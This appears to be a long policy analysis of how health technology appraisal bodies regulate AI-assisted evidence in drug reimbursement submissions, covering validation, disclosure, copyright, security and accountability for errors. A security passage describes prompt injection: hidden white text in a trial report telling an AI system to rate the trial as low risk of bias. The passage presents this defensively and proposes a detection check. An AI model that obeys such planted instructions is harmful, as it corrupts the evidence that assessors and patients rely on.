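Most of the rules that appraisal bodies have published on AI are general. A company should have a good reason for using AI, validate it, declare it and keep people involved. Much of this is advice. None of the bodies with published rules asks companies to calculate how far extraction errors change the cost-effectiveness ratio, although Canada's Drug Agency asks for something similar when the data come from patient records. Several countries seem to have no rules on the subject.

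### NICE's position statement

England's main document is NICE's *Use of AI in evidence generation*, a position statement from 15 August 2024. It remains in force and was still at version 1.0 in December 2025. It covers machine learning as well as language models, and applies to external assessment groups as well as companies. NICE sets out its expectations in 16 paragraphs under the heading *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting*.

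NICE wants organisations to use AI only when it has demonstrable value, and to explain their reasons. It says that if a more explainable and common method might be robust, a company should present that method first and use the less transparent one as a supplement. Taken literally, this would remove most of the time savings. Independent data extraction by two people is explainable and common, so the company with the colitis injection would still have to do it and could only add a language model's version. NICE probably does not mean this to apply to every task, because it lists screening and data extraction among the potential uses of AI, but readers cannot tell from the statement which tasks it covers.

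NICE says companies should carry out "careful technical and external validation" and present the results. It names no measure, threshold or sample size, and does not say whether the test must use the trials in the submission, so a company could cite its vendor's results on psoriasis trials in a submission for another disease. NICE also gives validation as an example of having "a capable and informed human in the loop". That blurs the difference between measuring a tool's error rate and having someone check its output, and a company might reasonably conclude that checking the output is enough.

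A company that plans to use AI should discuss its plans with NICE beforehand. It should declare its use of AI, explain why it chose the method, and report how it used the method and what work people did. It should also report the risks it identified and how it reduced them.

NICE is stricter about AI that estimates how well one treatment works compared with another, which it calls a higher-risk application. Companies should vary the assumptions, check the result against other suitable methods and compare it with the clinical evidence. Ideally, independent analysts would also test a machine-learning method on simulated data, following a plan they fixed in advance without seeing the outcomes. These expectations would apply, for example, if the company used machine learning to compare its trial patients with NHS patients on the older drug. It is less clear whether they apply to a language model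 that only writes the code for a standard indirect comparison, although the choices in that code can affect the result just as much.

### How binding the statement is

Almost all of these expectations are worded with "should". The only "must" for companies is that they report in detail any AI they used to extract or prepare real-world data, meaning data from routine care such as hospital records. The statement sets no penalty for failing to declare AI, and it is separate from the manual that governs appraisals. In a background chapter, *How this position statement was developed*, NICE says it would consider any change to the manual through its usual modular updates.

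NICE's power is therefore mostly practical. NICE and the external assessment group can ask about a method, and a committee can give less weight to evidence it does not trust. Both depend on someone knowing that the company used AI.

The background chapter also lists potential uses, from screening to building economic models, but NICE says that listing them does not mean it endorses or accepts them. It describes data extraction and writing code for meta-analyses as less well established than generating search strategies and screening studies. That ranking now looks doubtful for searching, because generative tools have done poorly in published comparisons.

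### NICE's principles for economic models

NICE's HTA Lab published much more detailed principles in October 2025, as an appendix to its report on generative AI in economic modelling. The principles are explicitly advisory and do not replace the manual, but NICE plans to incorporate them into the position statement.

Under NICE's principles, a company should set its performance measures in advance, including accuracy, error rate and the time people spend. It should compare accuracy with typical human error rates as well as with an ideal answer, and record which model version and prompt produced each output. To deal with random variation, it can fix the settings that control randomness, repeat the task or try different language models. The amount of human oversight should depend on the risk, and reviewers should have expertise in the stage they check, which may mean clinicians or data scientists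 as well as economists. A diagram should show which tasks people did and which the AI did.

The most useful item for checking judgment calls is an audit log of changes to the economic model, including data sources that the company considered and later dropped. An assessor could see from it that the company had replaced one set of quality-of-life values with another. But the principles do not cover how many times the company ran the whole analysis.

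While the methods are new, NICE also suggests that companies consider submitting a standard economic model alongside the AI-assisted one. The standard model would serve as the independent second version that Reason and colleagues recommend for finding errors. But producing it would use up most of the time the company hoped to save, and assessors would have two models to read.

In the principles, NICE gives priority to using AI to adapt, update and check economic models, and considers its value for building complex ones uncertain. NICE also sees high potential for AI in systematic reviews, but urges caution because of copyright, licensing and intellectual property. It does not cite the risk of omissions, which is at least as serious.

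NICE is developing a broader framework, called AI Methods for Evidence, as part of its work for the year ending March 2027. It will contain general principles and guidance on high-priority uses, and NICE intends to keep updating it. NICE has not announced when it will publish the framework or whether it will be binding.

### Canada

Canada's Drug Agency's *Position Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adapts NICE's statement and aligns with all of its positions. The paragraphs on validation, declaration and human involvement are almost identical. The Canadian statement differs slightly in that it allows AI only when users have adequately reduced the risks, adds a paragraph on ethics and refers to Canadian law. One of the laws it mentions, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, was only a bill, which had already lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

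The agency went further in July 2026 with guidance on real-world evidence. According to Smart & Biggar, a Canadian law firm, the guidance covers AI that extracts variables from unstructured data. For instance, the colitis company might have a language model read thousands of doctors' notes to find out how many patients on the older drug eventually needed surgery.

*Canada's Drug Agency issues guidance on AI-generated real-world evidence for HTA* (McCool) describes the agency's requirements. Companies should report the model and its version, its settings, the prompts, the training and test data, the expertise of the people who labelled the data, and how they settled disagreements. They should measure performance in relevant groups of patients, explain how the test data differ from the data in the analysis, and consider how extraction errors could affect the result. Human extraction should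 remain the main method where it gives robust results. People should be involved throughout, since the agency does not accept a "cursory sign off" at the end.

These rules address the risks much better than the general statement does, but they do not apply to a model that reads trial reports for a systematic review. One reason could be that assessors can usually check a number against a published trial report, but not against a patient's medical notes. However, they rarely have time to re-extract the data in a company's review.

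### Germany

IQWiG's *General Methods* (version 8.0, 19 December 2025) sets out how the German institute does its own work. Two people independently select studies for its full reviews. IQWiG says only that using AI for this step "cannot be ruled out in the future" and that it would judge a tool's suitability by international standards such as RAISE. It already uses validated machine-learning classifiers in its searches, for example to pick out randomised trials.

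Companies prepare their dossiers under the code of procedure of the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), which decides on the added benefit of new drugs in Germany. They must search bibliographic databases and trial registries, and IQWiG then evaluates the search and the selection of studies. Depending on what it finds, IQWiG can run its own search, repeat the selection, or check a random sample of the articles the company excluded.

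This check does not depend on whether the company declares its use of AI. If a language model wrongly rejected the head-to-head trial of the colitis drugs, a separate search might still find the trial. But IQWiG does not run every check on every dossier, and a small random sample could easily miss a single wrongly excluded trial. Neither of NICE's AI documents contains an equivalent check for omissions.

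### Other countries

*Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) in Health Technology Assessment* (2026), by Poimenidou, Nath and colleagues at the research company IQVIA, is the broadest recent check. They found no AI-specific guidance on submissions from the G-BA, Australia's Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee (PBAC), the Scottish Medicines Consortium (SMC), Sweden's TLV or Ireland's National Centre for Pharmacoeconomics (NCPE). France's HAS had itself tested AI, with promising preliminary results, but had set no requirements for companies. Ting and colleagues counted HAS among the bodies with some form of guidance, which is compatible with this finding because a body can issue guidance without setting rules for submissions.

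The survey does not include the European Union's joint clinical assessments, and IQWiG's methods leave them to the European framework. It is therefore unclear whether companies have to declare the use of AI in those dossiers.

| Document | Reason for using AI | Validation | Disclosure | Human oversight | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE position statement, 2024 | Demonstrable value; explainable methods first | "Technical and external", with no threshold | Use, choice of method, human input, risks | Capable and informed person; AI adds to human work | Expectations outside the manual |
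| NICE principles for economic models, 2025 | Clear added value over the alternatives | Measures set in advance; comparison with human error | Prompts, versions, audit log, dropped sources | At critical stages, according to risk | Advisory |
| Canada's Drug Agency position statement, 2025 | Adequately reduced risks; explainable methods first | Same as NICE's statement | Same as NICE's statement | Same as NICE's statement | Position statement |
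| Canada's Drug Agency guidance on real-world evidence, 2026 | Human extraction first where robust | By patient group; effect of errors on the analysis | Model, version, settings, prompts, test data | Active throughout | Guidance for one type of evidence |
| IQWiG *General Methods* 8.0, 2025 | No rule for companies | International standards such as RAISE, if IQWiG uses AI to select studies | No rule for companies | Two people select studies | Covers IQWiG's own work |
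| HAS, G-BA, PBAC, SMC, TLV, NCPE | No rule found | No rule found | No rule found | No rule found | None |

### The supposed shared standard

Summaries of these documents often make them sound firmer than they are. *Setting the Bar Without a Number*, a November 2026 conference abstract by Martin, Simon and Fox, reports a consensus among NICE, Canada's Drug Agency and IQWiG. According to the abstract, AI tools must have very high sensitivity and be shown to be non-inferior to two people working independently, meaning no worse by more than a small margin.

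Neither the English nor the Canadian position statement contains this standard, or any comparison with two reviewers. IQWiG has two people select studies, but for AI tools it refers to outside standards and sets no margin. NICE's closest advice is to compare AI with typical human error rates, but this applies to economic models and could mean one person's error rate. The claim may come from confusing the appraisal bodies' rules with those of Cochrane's CESAR study, which does use non-inferiority margins. Martin and colleagues updated their review with a web crawler running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but there is no evidence that it caused the mistake. They are right that no body has set a numerical threshold, and Poimenidou and colleagues agree.

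Another conference abstract wrongly reports that NICE, Canada's Drug Agency and IQWiG "recommended" AI for systematic reviews. NICE and the Canadian agency both state that they do not endorse the uses they list, and IQWiG only leaves open the possibility of using AI to select studies. A company that relied on the abstract might expect AI use to be accepted more readily in Germany than the documents justify.

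### What a full disclosure contains

Cochrane's template, which Flemyng reproduces, is the most practical model for a disclosure. It covers the tool, its version, its developer, the dates of use, the purpose, the reasons for trusting the output and its known limitations. The table applies the template to the colitis review, with invented details.

| Item in the template | Example answer |
|---|---|
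| Tool, version, developer, dates | Extraction software 4.1 and the language model it runs on, with the names of both developers; 2 to 20 February 2026 |
| Purpose | First extraction of outcome data from 40 trials |
| Settings or customisation | Prompts that name each outcome and time point; full text in a supplement |
| Human oversight | One reviewer checked every value from the head-to-head trial and every value the software marked as uncertain |
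| Validation in this review | Reviewers extracted about 370 items from 13 trials by hand before seeing the software's answers, and found no major errors in its version |
| Limitations | The software misreads scanned tables, so reviewers extracted three older trials by hand |

With these answers, an assessor would know which trials to recheck and could estimate that the rate of major errors is probably below 2%. A company could instead write, "We used AI to support data extraction, with human review." That discloses the use of AI and human input but gives an assessor almost nothing to act on.

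In RAISE, how much reviewers should disclose about a tool depends on its level among five levels of acceptable use. Flemyng explains that an acceptable tool needs only a short justification. For tools at the human verification level, reviewers should also describe how they checked the output. Tools that need validation within the review, such as those for screening and data extraction, require full disclosure, including the validation methods.

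Two newer checklists cover similar topics. ELEVATE-GenAI is for generative AI in health economics research, and PRISMA-trAIce adds AI to PRISMA, the standard reporting guideline for systematic reviews. Martin and colleagues note that both recommend reporting performance measures and validation methods. NICE tells developers of economic models to follow ELEVATE-GenAI when they document the language model, how others can reproduce the work, and how far the results apply elsewhere.

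The older checklists in NICE's 2024 statement fit language models less well. NICE recommends PALISADE for justifying the use of AI and TRIPOD+AI for explaining how researchers developed an AI model. A company that buys a general-purpose language model did not develop it and usually cannot describe its training data.

Even a complete Cochrane disclosure would leave out most hidden judgment calls. The template has no place for the number of times a company ran the tool, the prompts it tried and rejected, or the other choices it could have defended. A company could fill in every line truthfully after keeping only the most favourable of 20 runs. An appraisal body could partly address this by asking for the number of runs and the cost-effectiveness ratio from each one, although it would still have to trust the company's count.

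### Three declarations in 1,391 documents

Very few companies have declared any use of AI. In *AI/ML in HTA Evidence Synthesis* (2026), Gautam, Anwar and colleagues at the consultancy ConnectHEOR screened 1,391 documents from the previous three years (468 from NICE, 264 from Canada's Drug Agency and 659 from IQWiG). Only three, all from NICE, reported using AI or machine learning in a systematic review.

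NICE's pages help identify two of the cases. TA962, published on 28 March 2024, is the appraisal of olaparib for maintenance treatment of ovarian cancer. According to Gautam and colleagues, software used in that submission analysed the language of publications to suggest keywords and help update the review. In TA1071, the June 2025 appraisal of atezolizumab after lung cancer surgery, the company used an AI-assisted search to look for patient characteristics that might change the size of the treatment's benefit. Neither tool was used to decide which studies entered the review.

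The third case is the only one in which AI screened studies, but its number, TA11540, cannot be right. NICE's published guidance numbers had reached only the 1150s by May 2026, and TA1154 is a terminated appraisal of a bladder drug. NICE gives appraisals in progress a five-digit project number, so 11540 may be a project number, but nobody can confidently identify the appraisal without the drug's name.

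The other two cases have some independent support. Singh, Diaby and colleagues screened 288 NICE appraisals for *Where Is AI in Evidence Synthesis for NICE HTA Submissions?* (2025). They found the same two limited uses and no use of AI for screening or systematic data collection. One co-author works for Roche, which makes atezolizumab.

A newer review, *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in NICE Clinical Guidelines*, found more cases. It covers documents from January 2023 to 25 May 2026 and includes five published appraisals and three still in development. The larger number does not necessarily mean that disclosure is increasing, because this review also searched assessors' reports and was not limited to systematic reviews.

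That review also covered 29 of NICE's clinical guidelines, which advise doctors on treatment. All 29 reported using EPPI-Reviewer, a program for managing systematic reviews that includes AI functions. Twenty-one did not mention whether the reviewers had used those functions, seven reported using AI to put the most relevant records first, and one reported not using AI.

NICE's guideline developers don't have to follow a statement written for submissions, and NICE has published an official record of one classifier it uses to find randomised trials. But most guidelines don't report whether reviewers switched on a function in their software, so the absence of any mention of AI in a company's submission is weak evidence that the company didn't use it.

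### Why companies declare so little

NICE states in its plan for 2026/27 that it believes industry is using AI in health technology assessment, but companies have made only a handful of declarations of AI use. There are three main explanations for this gap.

Limited use of language models is a good explanation for the older documents. Companies finish their evidence months before an appraisal body publishes its decision, so much of the material Gautam and colleagues screened dates from 2023 and 2024, when the models were less capable. Limited use explains the newer documents less well. At the HTAi forum in January 2025, delegates already listed screening, data extraction and economic modelling among the most common uses of generative AI, though some of that work may have been pilots or reviews that companies never submitted.

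The lack of a clear duty to disclose AI use explains much of the non-disclosure. Almost half of the documents came from IQWiG, and Poimenidou and colleagues found no German rule on AI in company dossiers. The Canadian agency had no statement on AI until April 2025, and NICE had none until August 2024. The olaparib appraisal came out five months before NICE's statement, so the company reported its software without being asked. Companies can also overlook minor uses, as NICE's guideline developers seem to have done. NICE asks for a declaration "when AI is used" but gives no examples, so a company might not think to declare a ranking function in its screening software, or a consultant's use of a chatbot to fix some code.

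Fear of harsher scrutiny is plausible but has the least evidence. A company that declares its use of AI must explain its choice, present a validation, report the risks and provide evidence of its security measures. It can avoid this work by not declaring, and an assessor who sees only the finished tables may not be able to tell. Poimenidou and colleagues argue that the lack of agreed thresholds adds to the burden for companies that submit in several countries. However, external assessors have accepted the methods of openly AI-assisted reviews in at least one live appraisal.

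The low count therefore probably reflects older documents, a lack of disclosure duties and unreported minor use. Fear may become a larger cause as the duties become clearer and more demanding. An appraisal body could learn more by listing specific functions on its submission form, such as ranking records, extracting data and writing code, and requiring a yes or no for each. A company could be held to a "no" in a way that it can't be held to silence.

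### Copyright and licences

NICE's position statement makes the company responsible for complying with licences. The company has to know whether it may load copyrighted articles into the tool, how the tool handles them, whether it needs a business licence for the tool, and who owns the output.

For the colitis review, the company might have 40 trial reports that its staff may read but not upload to an outside service. It could buy further rights, run a language model on its own computers if the licence permits, or have people extract the data from the restricted articles. If it chooses the last option, the disclosure should list which trials the model read. Otherwise, readers could assume that an accuracy figure from the uploaded articles covers the whole review.

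A language model could also draft a new economic model by imitating those in past appraisals. But NICE requires anyone who wants to use its content for AI to apply for permission and a licence, and it charges a fee for international use.

NICE requires full access to the code of a company's economic model, but the company may not be free to share that code if the software's developer owns part of it. NICE's 2025 principles recommend publishing tools and code openly or, for proprietary software, supplying a container where feasible. A container packages a program with the supporting software it needs to run on another computer. Assessors still won't always be able to repeat the work, because many proprietary programs rely on a language model that stays on the developer's servers.

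### Confidential data and security

A submission can contain unpublished trial results, data on individual patients and commercial information. For economic modelling, NICE recommends encryption, access controls and logs of who used the system, and advises removing identifying details from patient data before using them to tune a model. It also suggests running the model locally, using a secure connection to a provider, or hosting an open model in the cloud. The 2024 statement refers more generally to data protection law and does not mention the confidential discounts that external assessment groups handle.

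In Germany, by contrast, IQWiG cannot include data in its assessments if the submitting party does not want them published, so the trial results it uses will become public anyway. But a company still has to protect those results until they are published, and patients' records permanently.

NICE also asks companies to consider attacks through data poisoning, which is manipulating the data an AI system relies on, and prompt injection, which is hiding instructions in material the model will read. For example, someone could add white text to a white page of a trial report, telling any AI system to rate the trial as having a low risk of bias. A reader would not see the instruction, but the software that converts the PDF to text could pass it on to the model.

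The usual checks would catch some of these attacks. If hidden text made the model report the wrong number of patients, a reviewer could find the error by opening the article. A lenient risk-of-bias rating would be harder to notice, because it would look like an ordinary difference of opinion. NICE wants companies to provide evidence of the steps they took against such manipulation, but does not specify what evidence would be enough. For a literature review, a company could compare the extracted text with what is visible on the page and report any differences, a check that is easy to automate.

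## Who answers for an error

A full disclosure lets an assessor see which tool a company used and how people checked its output, but it does not determine who must answer for a mistake that gets through.

People can be accountable in at least three ways: they can take responsibility for the work by signing it, explain how they reached a result and why they rejected the alternatives, or bear the consequences of an error, for example by repaying a fee, losing a licence or redoing the analysis. When two people screen studies by hand, these usually go together, because the people who sign the review also know, or wrote down, why they left a trial out. When a language model does the screening, a director can sign a review even though nobody on the team can explain why a particular trial is missing.

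### The official answer

Under NICE's position statement, the submitting organisation is accountable for everything in its submission and must make sure that every algorithm, model and dataset it used is fit for purpose. An external assessment group that uses AI likewise answers for its own report.

NICE states explicitly in its 2025 principles for economic models that a company using generative AI does not transfer accountability to the toolmaker or the appraisal body. An appraisal body that uses generative AI to evaluate a submission remains responsible for the final decision. NICE presents this as nothing new, since companies already had to answer for work they did with traditional tools.

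In a joint position statement from Cochrane and its partners, Flemyng and colleagues likewise hold authors accountable for the content, methods and findings of a systematic review, including the decision to use AI and its effect on the result. They ask less of toolmakers, who should publish how the tool works, how it performed in tests, its limitations, and clear terms and conditions. Trowman and colleagues report that delegates at the HTAi forum also wanted human accountability and agreed that AI should not replace a committee's deliberations.

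NICE is less clear about who within a company is accountable. Its position statement refers to the organisation, while its principles for economic models refer to "the human user in the submitting organisation". That user might be a junior analyst. Often the person running the tool works for a consultancy rather than the submitting organisation.

### A missing trial, a year later

Suppose the company with the colitis injection hires a consultancy to write its systematic review. The consultancy's search returns 4,000 records, and a language model screens them. The model rejects the record of the only trial that compared the injection directly with the older drug, a university trial whose abstract refers to the injection by an old code name. A person checks the records the model kept, but not the ones it rejected.

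The company signs the submission, the external assessment group does not notice the gap, and the committee recommends the injection at £28,000 per QALY. A year later, a gastroenterologist asks why the guidance does not mention the trial.

The missing trial found the older drug better by 1 point, which is enough to cancel the injection's advantage in the indirect comparison that the committee saw. With that trial included, the pooled difference is zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.4 to 2.4. If the drugs are equally good, the NHS is paying £14,000 more per patient over ten years for no extra health. Spread evenly, that is £1.4 million a year for every 1,000 patients, which could have bought about 56 QALYs elsewhere at £25,000 per QALY.

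The consultancy had the best chance of noticing, because the record was in its own search results. If it kept a log of the model version, prompt and decision for each record, it can find the rejection in seconds. Without one, rerunning the model may not reproduce the decision. The consultancy can also ask the model why it would reject such a trial, but the model will generate a new explanation, which may have little to do with the original decision a year earlier.

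A senior medical officer at the company signed the statement on trial data that NICE requires. The officer could have checked that the data were complete for the company's own trials. Checking for a university's trial is harder, although someone in the medical department may well have known about it, perhaps because the company supplied the drug. The signature records who took responsibility, but not why the trial is missing.

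The assessors could have found the trial by repeating part of the search or asking a specialist, but they would not have found it from the submission. Reviewers usually list the articles they excluded after reading them in full, but give only a total for records they rejected based on the abstract. The trial is one of perhaps 3,800 records in that total.

The committee had no direct way of knowing about the trial. The maker of the older drug had the strongest motive to point it out, and could have done so during consultation if the company knew about it.

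### Which remedies are left

| Remedy | Who could use it | Position after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The company | Possible, but the company would be arguing against its own product |
| Review of the guidance | NICE | Possible, and the only remedy that deals directly with the recommendation |
| Appeal to NICE's appeal panel | Organisations with consultee status | Too late |
| Judicial review in the courts | Anyone with a sufficient interest | Normally too late, since the usual limit is three months |
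| Contract claim | The company, against its consultancy | Possible, but the company has lost little |

NICE can review its guidance without proof that anybody was at fault. The review takes time, though, and the NHS has to keep funding the injection until NICE changes its recommendation.

An appeal would probably have failed even if someone had found the missing trial in time. According to NICE's *Technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies appeals*, consultees have 15 days from the final draft guidance to appeal. They can argue that NICE acted unfairly or exceeded its powers, or that the recommendation is unreasonable in the light of the evidence submitted to it. NICE counts a recommendation as unreasonable only if it is obviously wrong, illogical or absurd. Nobody had submitted the trial, and the recommendation was reasonable on the evidence the committee had.

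The organisation most likely to object to an error may have no right of appeal. Makers of comparator drugs normally take part in NICE appraisals as commentators, and NICE does not let commentators appeal.

Appeals against appraisal decisions often succeed. *When The Outcome of An Appraisal Is Not Nice* (2017) counted 75 appeal decisions, of which 33 upheld the appeal on at least one ground, most often unfairness. Most of those appeals came from manufacturers, which know their own evidence and have good reason to read the committee's reasoning closely, but have no reason to appeal an omission that helps them.

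### Contracts with consultants and toolmakers

The company contracts with the consultancy, the consultancy with the software vendor, and often the vendor with the developer of the underlying language model. The NHS and its patients are not parties to any of these contracts.

In the colitis case, the company gained a recommendation because of the consultancy's error. The company has little to claim for until NICE reverses the guidance, and even then it would be seeking compensation for sales it should not have made. The NHS lost money but did not hire the consultancy.

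The position would change if the missing trial had favoured the injection by 4 points and NICE had refused the drug without it. The company would have lost sales and would have a strong reason to claim against the consultancy, which under English law must normally work with reasonable care and skill. Whether it had done so would depend partly on what other consultancies were doing at the time. Checking only the records that a model kept might have passed as normal in 2024 but might count as careless today.

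The consultancy would then try to recover its losses from the software vendor. Software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability, often at the fees the customer has paid, and include a warning to check the output. If the consultancy paid £10,000 a year for the tool, it might recover no more than that for an error that cost millions. The main financial risk therefore tends to stay with the consultancy or the company, which fits the official view that using a tool does not shift responsibility. This also gives vendors only a weak financial reason to prevent rare but serious errors.

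Besides checking licensing terms, as NICE tells companies to do, a company could use its contract to require the consultancy to keep a record of every screening decision for as long as the guidance is in force, report any change of model, and let NICE's assessors see the records. These terms are easy to add before the work starts, but nobody can recreate missing records afterwards.

### What courts will examine

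English courts have forced NICE to be more open, but they do not decide whether it read the evidence correctly. The leading case is *Eisai v NICE*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 2008. NICE had restricted a group of Alzheimer's drugs to patients with moderately severe disease. It had given the manufacturers a read-only copy of the economic model, so they could not change an assumption and see how the result changed.

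The case summary *Eisai Ltd, Regina (on the Application of) v National Institute for Health* quotes Lord Justice Richards, who found that fairness required NICE to release the fully working version of the model. Without it, the companies were at a significant disadvantage in challenging the model's reliability. NICE had said that release could add two to three months to the appraisal, but Richards thought that courts should be very slow to let such considerations stand in the way of fairness. According to Casemine's *Eisai Ltd, R (on the application of) v. National Institute for Health*, NICE also argued that quality control of the model was its own job, but the court held that the companies were entitled to test the model themselves.

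PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling* reports that NICE had to give the working model to all consultees, who then had 42 days to comment. The companies won another chance to argue their case, but did not win a decision that the drugs were worth funding.

*Health technology appraisal and the courts* (Syrett, 2010) describes two later cases that show how far the principle goes. In *Servier v NICE*, NICE had withheld a model for an osteoporosis drug because it had promised confidentiality. The High Court held that NICE should have taken all reasonable steps to get permission to release the model. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v NICE*, the company complained that it had not received NICE's modified version of an arthritis model. The company lost because it had written the original model and could test alternative assumptions itself.

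An appraisal body that builds or alters an economic model with a closed AI tool should expect the same treatment. If the tool produces ordinary code or a spreadsheet, the body can release that file, and companies can test it without access to the tool. A promise of confidentiality to a software vendor would be a weak excuse for withholding it. None of these cases covered how an analyst chose inputs or excluded a trial, so they do not establish a right to see a screening log.

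The rulings also protect companies from unfairness by NICE, not the other way round. NICE's access to a company's model comes from its own submission requirements, which call for working code but not a record of how the code was produced.

Syrett compared challenges to appraisal bodies in England, Australia and New Zealand. Companies or patients won four of them, in each case only on the argument about fair procedure. Arguments about the evidence routinely failed. In Australia, for example, Pfizer won because the appraisal committee for medicines had held figures on the overuse of a rival treatment against Viagra without telling Pfizer, which therefore had no chance to respond. The judge in *Servier* wrote that he had neither the right nor the expertise to review the substance of NICE's decisions. A court with that attitude would not recalculate the colitis comparison, but it might intervene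 if NICE had known about the missing trial and concealed it.

Disclosure is still disputed. In 2025 Eisai objected that it had received NHS England's estimate of infusion costs only shortly before a committee meeting, and NICE accepted this as a valid point for appeal.

### Giving reasons

Courts also expect NICE to give reasons, as the osteoporosis case shows. A large trial of Servier's drug, strontium ranelate, had too few patients to show whether the drug prevented hip fractures. A later analysis of older women at high risk found 36% fewer hip fractures with the drug than with placebo. The European Medicines Agency accepted that analysis, but NICE's committee did not and assumed a 15% reduction instead.

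In the Court of Appeal's *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2010), Lady Justice Smith accepted that the committee's final draft had given no reason for not relying on the subgroup analysis. The academic assessors had objected that the subgroup was not a true randomised comparison, but the committee had neither expressly adopted their view nor mentioned it. The High Court judge had accepted a witness statement in which NICE explained its thinking, because he took it to describe what the committee had thought at the time and not to offer a justification made up afterwards.

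If an assessor's language model marks a trial as unreliable and nobody writes down why, any explanation the model gives later is a made-up justification. The assessor needs to record their own reason when they make the decision.

### How far EU law reaches

The European Union's Transparency Directive (89/105/EEC) covers national decisions on medicine prices and reimbursement. An authority that refuses to reimburse a medicine must give the company reasons based on objective and verifiable criteria, and must tell it how to challenge the decision. A company could rely on these requirements if an agency refused its drug because of an AI-generated critique that nobody could reproduce.

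The duty to give reasons protects applicants whose medicines an authority refuses. The colitis decision was favourable, so this duty would not help anyone who thought the evidence incomplete. The directive also no longer binds England. When it did, it gave companies limited help in court. In the arthritis case, the court rejected Bristol-Myers Squibb's argument that the UK had not fully communicated its cost-effectiveness criteria to the European Commission.

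The EU AI Act seems even less relevant to this kind of drafting, although several appraisal bodies appear to rely on it. In *Current GenAI Policy in HTA* (2026), Bishop, Woolnough and colleagues looked at the appraisal bodies of England, Germany, France, Italy and Spain and found that all but England's deferred to EU frameworks, including the AI Act.

The Act's most demanding rules apply to uses it classes as high-risk. The closest use on the list is AI that public authorities use to decide whether individuals qualify for benefits or services, including health care. Neither a tool that screens abstracts for a company nor one that helps to assess a drug for a whole population does this. An amendment has also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

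The Act also requires organisations to disclose when AI produced text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Most assessment reports would easily qualify for that exception. A German or French company that looked to the AI Act for guidance on its dossier would therefore find almost nothing about validation, omissions or who is liable for an error.

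### What happened to consultancies that got it wrong

The best-documented cases of AI errors in commissioned reports come from other areas of government. As of early December 2026, there were no public reports of AI-invented references in a reimbursement submission. That is only mildly reassuring, since companies rarely declare AI use, and *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Evidence and Dossier Development* (2025) concludes that it is probably under-reported in dossiers.

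In Australia, the employment department hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte's report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and cited academic papers that did not exist. Deloitte corrected the report and disclosed in the revised version that part of the work had used a set of tools based on GPT-4o. According to Malay Mail (2025), the department itself had licensed those tools.

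The client had supplied the tool, but Deloitte still gave a partial refund. CFO Dive reports that it was just over A$97,000, or 22% of a contract worth about A$440,000. Deloitte did not change its recommendations. It told the Associated Press that the matter had been "resolved directly with the client" (Newsday, 2025), so the case set no legal precedent.

In the colitis case, a similar refund would be small compared with the extra cost to the NHS. If the consultancy had charged £100,000 for the review, a 22% refund would be £22,000, while the NHS would spend an extra £1.4 million a year for every 1,000 patients. The refund would also go to the company rather than the NHS.

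In a second case, Deloitte's Canadian firm wrote a C$1.6 million health staffing plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, and at least four of its citations did not exist. Some credited real researchers with articles they had not written. In The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report* (November 2025), the firm said it was "fully responsible for the quality of our work". It stood by its recommendations and did not answer the newspaper's question about a refund.

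A resident complained to the province's accounting regulator, which can suspend or restrict a firm's licence. In May 2026 the regulator replied that it had no jurisdiction, because the contract was with Deloitte Inc., the consulting company, and only the accounting firm, Deloitte LLP, was registered with it (Brake, 2026, *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*). The scandal did lead the province to change its policy on disclosing AI in public procurement.

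Unlike accountants, health economists and systematic reviewers have no licensing body, so a consultancy that makes a serious error in a reimbursement submission risks its reputation and its fee but not a licence. Companies choose consultancies partly on reputation, and a public scandal would cost one a lot of business. That deterrent works only if somebody discovers the error and traces it to the consultancy.

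Invented references are the easiest errors to discover, because any reader can look for the article. Courts can also act on them. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a US federal judge found the health department had based its teenage pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist. A judge who would not choose between two experts' readings of a trial can still establish that a trial never happened, but the colitis case contains no false citation.

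### Are the existing rules enough?

NICE's position implies that existing rules on responsibility are largely adequate for AI errors. A company has always answered for its consultants, software and spreadsheets, and it would make no sense to excuse an error because a language model made it. Clear responsibility also gives a company a reason to check its submission before signing. Any special scheme for AI errors would have to distinguish them from human ones, which is difficult when people and software wrote the submission together. Deloitte's refund in Australia fits this view, since the company paid it without any new law and without blaming the toolmaker.

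Perrault, Khiat and Tunstall, in *Who Is Responsible?* (2026), a conference abstract from a market-access consultancy, take the opposite view. They describe a "critical accountability vacuum" and found no appraisal body with an explicit policy on companies' use of AI in submissions. That is overstated, because NICE's statement has covered companies' submissions since 2024 and names the accountable party. Their claim that nobody has settled who is liable when AI-assisted work contains errors is better supported, since NICE sets no consequence for the party it names.

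The colitis case supports parts of both arguments. The company is clearly accountable, but missing logs and closed tools can leave it unable to explain the omission. The loss falls mostly on the NHS, which has no claim against the consultancy. People working without AI can also leave out a trial and keep poor notes, and the NHS would be no better protected. But a human reviewer can sometimes remember the decision, and a model can make the same unexplained choice in many submissions at once.

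NICE's 2025 principles describe audit logs and runnable copies of closed tools, which would fill some of this gap if the principles were binding. NICE also suggests that the appraisal body or an independent overseer could audit AI outputs, which nobody routinely does now. Auditing every submission would be expensive, but auditing a random sample might be enough to make companies keep their records.

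An easier step would deal with the colitis case directly. The company could submit a spreadsheet of all 4,000 records, showing the decision on each and whether a person or a model made it. The consultancy's software already holds most of this information. An assessor, a rival company or a gastroenterologist could then look up a trial they knew about and quickly see that the search had found it but a model had rejected it.
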